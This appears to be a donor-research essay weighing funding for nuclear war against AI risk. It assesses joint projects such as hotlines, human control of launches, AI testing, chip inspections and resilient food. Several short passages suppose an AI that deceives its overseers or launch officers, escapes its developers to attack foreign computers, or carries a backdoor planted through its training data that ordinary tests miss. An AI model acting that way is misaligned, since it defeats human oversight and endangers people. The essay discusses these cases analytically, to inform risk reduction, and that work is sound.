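The goals call for different projects. Someone worried about nuclear winter would concentrate on wars in which hundreds of warheads hit cities. Someone worried about world politics after a war could care a great deal about even ten warheads, especially if they hit capitals.

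Aird tentatively ranked the long-term effects of nuclear war first, training and credibility second, and near-term harm close to the bottom. Two people told him that their organisations saw the benefits to other causes as a major argument for nuclear work. He worried that this was motivated reasoning, because cybersecurity might provide equally good training. Nuclear work is a means to something else in five of the eight goals on his list, which a nuclear specialist could find a little insulting. One of those five, however, is to correct errors that Aird thought effective altruists were prone to, such as overlooking how states actually behave. He moved to other work before finishing his nuclear research.

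Some AI-focused organisations seek out people from older fields. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) describes an 18-month project with the Future of Life Institute on how AI affects nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks. The project also looked for lessons from other technologies that could help govern AI. Angela Kellett, who wrote the article and began her career in nuclear nonproliferation, concludes that AI changes the speed, scale and complexity of existing risks and how they interact. If she is right, AI work also needs people who understand those risks. Donor research has used outside expertise too, as when Ruhl printed a review by Scouras near the front of his 2023 guide. The complaint about expertise therefore fits the wider community better than the few funders and researchers who specialise in nuclear risk.

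### Is the nuclear share too small?

Defenders often answer the complaint about money by saying that governments already work on nuclear safety. 80,000 Hours guesses that governments spend about $10 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk, but most of this goes to stopping terrorists and new states from getting weapons, which existing nuclear powers can agree on. Much less goes to preventing a large war between those powers, so the charity discounts its total to $1 billion.

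Manheim added that experts largely agree there is little more to be done except at the margin. A colleague of Ruhl's at Founders Pledge replied that nuclear grantmakers say there are plenty of good projects and too little money for them. Manheim then corrected part of his comment, acknowledging that Longview had paid more attention to nuclear risk as other donors left.

A better defence is that no single community has to match the ideal division of the whole world's effort. 80,000 Hours calls that division the "world portfolio" and tells people to look for the largest gaps in it. If others already cover nuclear war, a movement that puts 3 per cent of its people there may be sensibly filling larger gaps elsewhere.

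Whether others cover nuclear war depends on whom one counts. Dividing $1 billion by a salary of $50,000 gives a crude figure of 20,000 people working on nuclear risk, more than twice the charity's estimate for all AI risks. Outside government, the charity counts about 70 staff at three of the largest nuclear organisations and guesses that around 30 effective altruists work on the issue. 80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference* puts the number working on AI alignment and control at about 1,000, roughly ten times those two nuclear groups combined. But 30 people are a substantial addition to so small a field, so effective altruists could be neglecting nuclear war less than most other people do.

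Some critics think these communities still give nuclear war too much weight. In a comment on *Nuclear weapons safety and security career review*, Grilo pressed 80,000 Hours to lower its estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war. He thinks even human extinction through nuclear war would probably not be an existential catastrophe, presumably because another intelligent species could evolve. If he is right, a strict longtermist should probably leave work on nuclear war to others. This criticism has much less force against people who care about those who would die in the war.

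The complaint about money has the best support of the three. In the 2022 tournament's forecasts, AI's lead over nuclear war as an extinction risk is far smaller than its lead in philanthropic funding. Someone who accepts extinction as the right measure can therefore still think the nuclear share is too small, as long as government money funds different work from philanthropy. Even Denkenberger, who works on nuclear risk, thinks AI safety should get more money in total, but he claims that preparing to feed people after a nuclear winter is neglected enough to be competitive with AI safety.

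The nuclear field is partly to blame for its lack of money. Joan Rohlfing of the Nuclear Threat Initiative has said that it failed to connect nuclear risk to people's daily lives or to make a convincing case to donors. She observed that by mid-2020 the MacArthur Foundation's leadership had changed and its chief nuclear grant-maker had left, so nobody inside it remained to argue for the nuclear programme. *Pulse 2024*, a survey of 4,890 American adults, fits her account. Respondents rated nuclear weapons as a very important issue but showed relatively little support for donating to the cause, perhaps because they didn't know of anything useful their money could do.

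## What work reduces both dangers?

If the same projects reduced both dangers, how donors rank nuclear war and AI would matter less. Candidates include better hotlines, inspections of data centres, and promises to keep people in charge of nuclear launches. But a project that reduces only one danger might still do more good for the same money.

### A test for joint projects

A joint project is the better buy only if

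nuclear benefit per dollar + AI benefit per dollar > benefit per dollar of the best specialised project

Both benefits must be measured in the same unit, such as expected lives saved. Only one specialised project appears on the right because the same dollar can't fund two projects. Splitting the money between the best nuclear project and the best AI project would give the average of their benefits, which is never more than the better one would achieve with all the money.

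The numbers in this table are invented.

| Project | Nuclear lives saved per $1 million | AI lives saved per $1 million | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best nuclear-only project | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Best AI-only project | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Crisis hotline | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Inspections of AI chips | 150 | 500 | 650 |

The hotline helps with both dangers but fails the test. The inspections pass, but only narrowly. If a donor thinks all the AI figures should be multiplied by the same factor, the inspections remain the best choice only when that factor is between 0.7 and 1.5. Below that range the nuclear-only project is best, and above it the AI-only project is. Someone who is convinced that one danger is far more important should therefore usually fund specialised work on it.

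Joint projects look better to a donor who is unsure of the factor. If it is equally likely to be 0.4 or 2, the inspections save an average of 750 lives per $1 million, against 720 for the AI-only project and 500 for the nuclear-only one. This is true even though the inspections are not the best choice at either value.

### Keeping people in charge of nuclear launches

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) adds that they wanted military AI developed prudently. The agreement on human control was the two countries' first such statement, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary also included the point about human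 control.

A year later, the UN General Assembly went further with its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands human control and oversight of entire nuclear command and control systems, including any AI in them. The resolution, which is not legally binding, also urges nuclear states to publish policies ruling out systems that start a launch decision by themselves.

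The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

The vote makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because the United States, China, Britain and France had already endorsed human control. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) explain the objections in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. Russia wanted the nuclear states to discuss the matter among themselves first. The three Western powers complained that the text left out AI's possible benefits for nuclear command. Pakistan thought the text covered too few of the risks.

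Diplomats have made little progress since. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) reports that this year's Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference failed to address AI's connection with nuclear weapons. In July, more than a dozen Nobel laureates signed a declaration on the subject in Rome (Diaz-Maurin, *AI for peace*, 2026). On 4 December, the 75 states that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control, but all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted their conference (95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026).

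A promise like the one in Lima preserves the chance that somebody like Petrov will doubt an alarm, but it prevents only the wars that a machine would start on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automatic launches account for 1 per cent of nuclear risk and bad AI advice to human leaders for 10 per cent. Perfect compliance with the Lima statement would remove only the 1 per cent.

The UN's broader demand could cover some of that advice, but Mennesson and Harjani point out that nobody has settled what counts as control or oversight. AI is already in use. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, quotes the head of US Strategic Command calling AI "integral" to the command's mission. Governments also have no good way to check one another's promises, because a rival allowed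 to examine the software could learn how to attack the system.

The benefit for AI risk is smaller still. Keeping AI away from the launch controls removes one route to disaster, but a system able to outwit its overseers could deceive the officers who hold the controls or use some other weapon. The statement may be worth more as a precedent, because it shows that the United States and China can agree on at least one limit to what AI may do. Such promises take little effort, so even a small effect could pass the test, though repeating them probably adds less each time.

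### Hotlines that work in a crisis

A hotline lets a leader ask a rival about a suspicious radar signal before deciding how to respond. Ordinary lines may fail in a war, when leaders need them most. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Giving Tuesday 2026* (2026) lists CATALINK as one of the institute's projects. It aims to build a resilient global communications system that could stop conflicts from starting or escalating.

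The value of a backup depends on how often the ordinary lines would fail and how often talking would help. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the lines are down in a tenth of the crises that lead to nuclear war, and that a conversation would prevent one in five of those wars. A perfect backup would then remove 2 per cent of the risk. The 2024 survey of nuclear specialists doesn't give a real figure, because it included a secure crisis network only as part of a set of six policies.

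Hotlines could help with AI in two ways. As fake audio and video improve, leaders will have more need for a channel where they can be sure who is speaking. And if an AI system escaped its developers and attacked computers abroad, the government of its home country could use a hotline to explain that it had not ordered the attack and to ask for help stopping it. A hotline would not prevent the system from escaping.

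A hotline is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. This is a reason to fund relationships between rival governments as well as the equipment that connects them. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) includes $400,000 for Inter Mediate to strengthen crisis channels between four pairs of rivals: the United States and China, India and Pakistan, India and China, and the United States and North Korea. For three of the four pairs, the case for the grant rests almost entirely on preventing nuclear war.

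### Testing AI before it enters nuclear command

Armies are unlikely to keep AI out of nuclear command, so another option is to test it thoroughly before using it. Data from real crises is scarce, and Mennesson and Harjani also point to a lack of benchmarks for judging such systems. They warn that a system that does well in simulations may still fail in practice.

If a system passes *n* independent tests without a mistake, the highest error rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is roughly

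3 / *n*

A system that correctly handled all 60 incidents on Baum's list of near misses could still get about one in 20 future incidents wrong. Ruling out an error rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 tests without an error. Nearly all of them would have to be simulated, so the result would be only as reliable as the simulations.

Sabotage is harder to detect. An enemy who tampers with a system's training data could teach it to ignore one kind of threat. The system would behave normally until that threat appeared, so thousands of ordinary tests might never reveal the fault.

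The double benefit is most convincing for research on detecting hidden behaviour in AI systems. Armies and AI safety researchers both want to know whether a system that behaves well under testing will behave differently later, either because somebody tampered with it or because it learned to pursue the wrong aim. A method that finds hidden behaviour in one case might find it in the other. The main obstacle is that armies may not share what they learn from classified systems.

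As with better warning systems, though, the gain could disappear if good test results led officers to rely on AI much more.

### Checking AI agreements as inspectors check missiles

Governments that don't trust each other have decades of experience with arms control agreements. New START let each side carry out up to 18 on-site inspections a year, and each used satellites to watch the other's missiles. Several proposals would apply similar methods to AI.

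*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is one of the most detailed proposals for an AI treaty. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that limits how much computing anyone may use to train an AI system.

| Arithmetic operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
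| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times as much. To enforce the limits, the coalition would track chips from the factory. Any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would be allowed only in a monitored building. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips.

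AI is in some ways harder to inspect than missiles. A silo stays in place and has one purpose, whereas the same chips can run a harmless chatbot or train a dangerous model. Progress in software also weakens any fixed limit on computing. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needs ten times the legal limit today would fit under it in about two years. The proposal therefore also restricts research, relying on interviews and whistleblowers to catch violations.

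Checks built into AI chips could reduce the need for inspectors. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes attaching a small security processor to each chip, which could prove to outsiders what the chip has done and limit what it does next. Each government would worry that the other had built in a secret weakness. One answer is to use two security processors, one from each side, and lock the device if their results differ.

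Inspectors would also examine a random sample of finished devices. If they test a share *p* of them and a cheat has altered *n*, then

chance that the sample includes an altered device = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With one device in 1,000 tested, the chances are as follows.

| Altered devices | Chance of testing at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Sampling is therefore good at catching a government trying to train a powerful model in secret, because that takes thousands of chips, but it is poor at preventing theft. Aarne and Petrie think a single altered device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system.

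If the limits work, they reduce AI risk directly. They could also reduce nuclear risk, because a government that can see that its rival is not close to superintelligence has less reason to attack. The size of that benefit depends on how much nuclear danger the AI race creates, which is very uncertain. Inspections could also do harm. The institute's researchers accept that verification might leak sensitive information, and if the agreement collapsed, each side would know exactly where the other's data centres were.

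Politics is the larger problem. The institute's researchers say the political will for their agreement doesn't yet exist. The United States has turned against even much weaker measures. It supported a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, warning of "a global governance regime" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Research on verification could still be worthwhile, because it takes years and governments that suddenly wanted an agreement would need the methods at once.

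### Calmer relations between Washington and Beijing

Better relations between the United States and China would make a war over Taiwan less likely and give both countries less reason to rush AI development. Almost every other measure that might reduce both dangers also depends on better relations, since neither government will admit inspectors or answer a hotline without some trust.

If a war between the United States and China accounts for about a fifth of the nuclear danger, as the 2024 survey suggests, halving the risk of that war would reduce the total by only about a tenth. Better relations between the two countries could have a larger effect on AI risk, because most of the leading developers are based there. However, companies within each country would still compete, so better relations between the governments would not end the AI race by themselves.

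It is also unclear what a donor could do about it. Trade, Taiwan and domestic politics shape the relationship far more than any foundation does. Unofficial talks between specialists are cheap and sometimes produce ideas that governments later adopt, but nobody can say how much a million dollars spent on them would reduce either danger.

### Food and refuges

Resilient foods are those that people could produce with little sunlight or after much of industry had failed. Examples include seaweed, sugar made from wood, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. In the largest war Xia modeled, the world could produce only about 1,080 calories per person per day. Relief agencies plan for about 2,100, so to feed everyone, resilient foods would have to supply nearly as many calories as all other food combined.

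The same preparations would help in some AI catastrophes, such as an attack with a crop disease designed using AI, or a cyberattack that shuts down the power and transport that farming depends on. But the best foods may differ. Factories that grow bacteria on gas could be very useful if smoke from a nuclear war blocked sunlight, but they might not run in a long blackout.

If preparing resilient food would prevent a tenth of the deaths from nuclear war, it would prevent 16 million of the 160 million expected deaths in the middle case for people alive today. If hunger causes a fifth of the 190 million expected deaths from AI, and preparation prevents a tenth of those hunger deaths, it would save another 3.8 million people. Both shares are guesses, but on these numbers resilient food mainly reduces deaths from nuclear war, and its benefit for AI risk is about a quarter as large.

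A sealed refuge with a year of supplies would protect its occupants better from an engineered disease than from a decade of failed harvests. Farmland in New Zealand would be more useful if harvests failed. Neither refuge would offer much protection from an AI system that kept searching for survivors.

### The work that donors fund now

A few donors already fund work on AI and nuclear weapons together. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) announced seven grants on how new technologies affect nuclear risk, and several of the foundation's January 2026 grants also relate to AI. The table lists the most relevant grants from both rounds, except Inter Mediate's.

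| Recipient | Grant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Arms Control Association and partners | $500,000 | Safety recommendations for AI in nuclear operations |
| Federation of American Scientists and a British partner | $500,000 | Effects of new technologies on submarines and mobile missiles |
| Rhode Island School of Design | $500,000 | Effects of new technologies on nuclear decisions in a crisis |
| Search for Common Ground | $450,000 | A simulator that uses AI to test ways of calming a crisis |
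| Institute for Security and Technology | $400,000 | A programme to close the knowledge gap between nuclear policy and AI |

These grants total $2.35 million, less than 1 per cent of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in August 2026 alone. Most deal with AI as a cause of nuclear war, so they are better described as nuclear work on a new problem than as work that reduces both dangers. They would do little about an AI system that took control without using nuclear weapons.

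The Institute for Security and Technology comes closer to covering both dangers. Its AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator gives mid-career national security staff hands-on technical training. In other programmes, the institute studies AI in nuclear command and the oversight of AI systems that could improve themselves. Training people in both subjects may be a better use of money for reducing both dangers than most of the research, because few people understand both and those who do could later work on either.

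### When reducing one danger raises the other

The most serious conflict is over the use of force. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would begin with sanctions and other ordinary pressure on countries that broke the rules, but also provides for disrupting their AI development if necessary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute, went further in *Time* in 2023, arguing that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large AI training runs.

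The test works for such proposals if the harm is counted as a negative benefit. In the middle case, an AI catastrophe kills 3.2 billion people on average and a nuclear one 2 billion. Counting only people alive today, a threat that cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by 1 percentage point would therefore be worth making only if it raised the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by less than 1.6 points. Someone concerned with the long-term future might accept a larger increase. If one in five AI catastrophes destroys the whole future, and a large nuclear war destroys 3 per cent of its value on average, the limit is 6.7 points.

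That second limit should worry people who reason this way, because they could justify enormous risks with just two guesses. They also assume that the threat will work. A rival might hide its project instead of stopping it, leaving the world with a higher risk of nuclear war and an AI project that outsiders couldn't monitor.

Restricting chip exports is a milder example. The Institute for Security and Technology has a programme to close gaps in the enforcement of American export controls. These controls can slow AI development in China and keep chips away from people who would misuse them. But China may see them as an attempt to hold it back permanently, which would make cooperation on nuclear weapons harder. Relaxing the controls could improve relations but speed up the AI race.

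Keeping AI out of early-warning systems involves a similar trade-off. It would prevent some false alarms and fabricated intelligence, but it would also rule out software that might have recognised that the 1983 alarm was caused by sunlight on clouds. Britain, France and the United States raised nearly the same objection at the UN. A rule that allowed AI to cast doubt on an alarm but never to confirm one would keep much of the benefit, but it would give an enemy planning an attack a reason to tamper with the software so that it dismissed a real warning.
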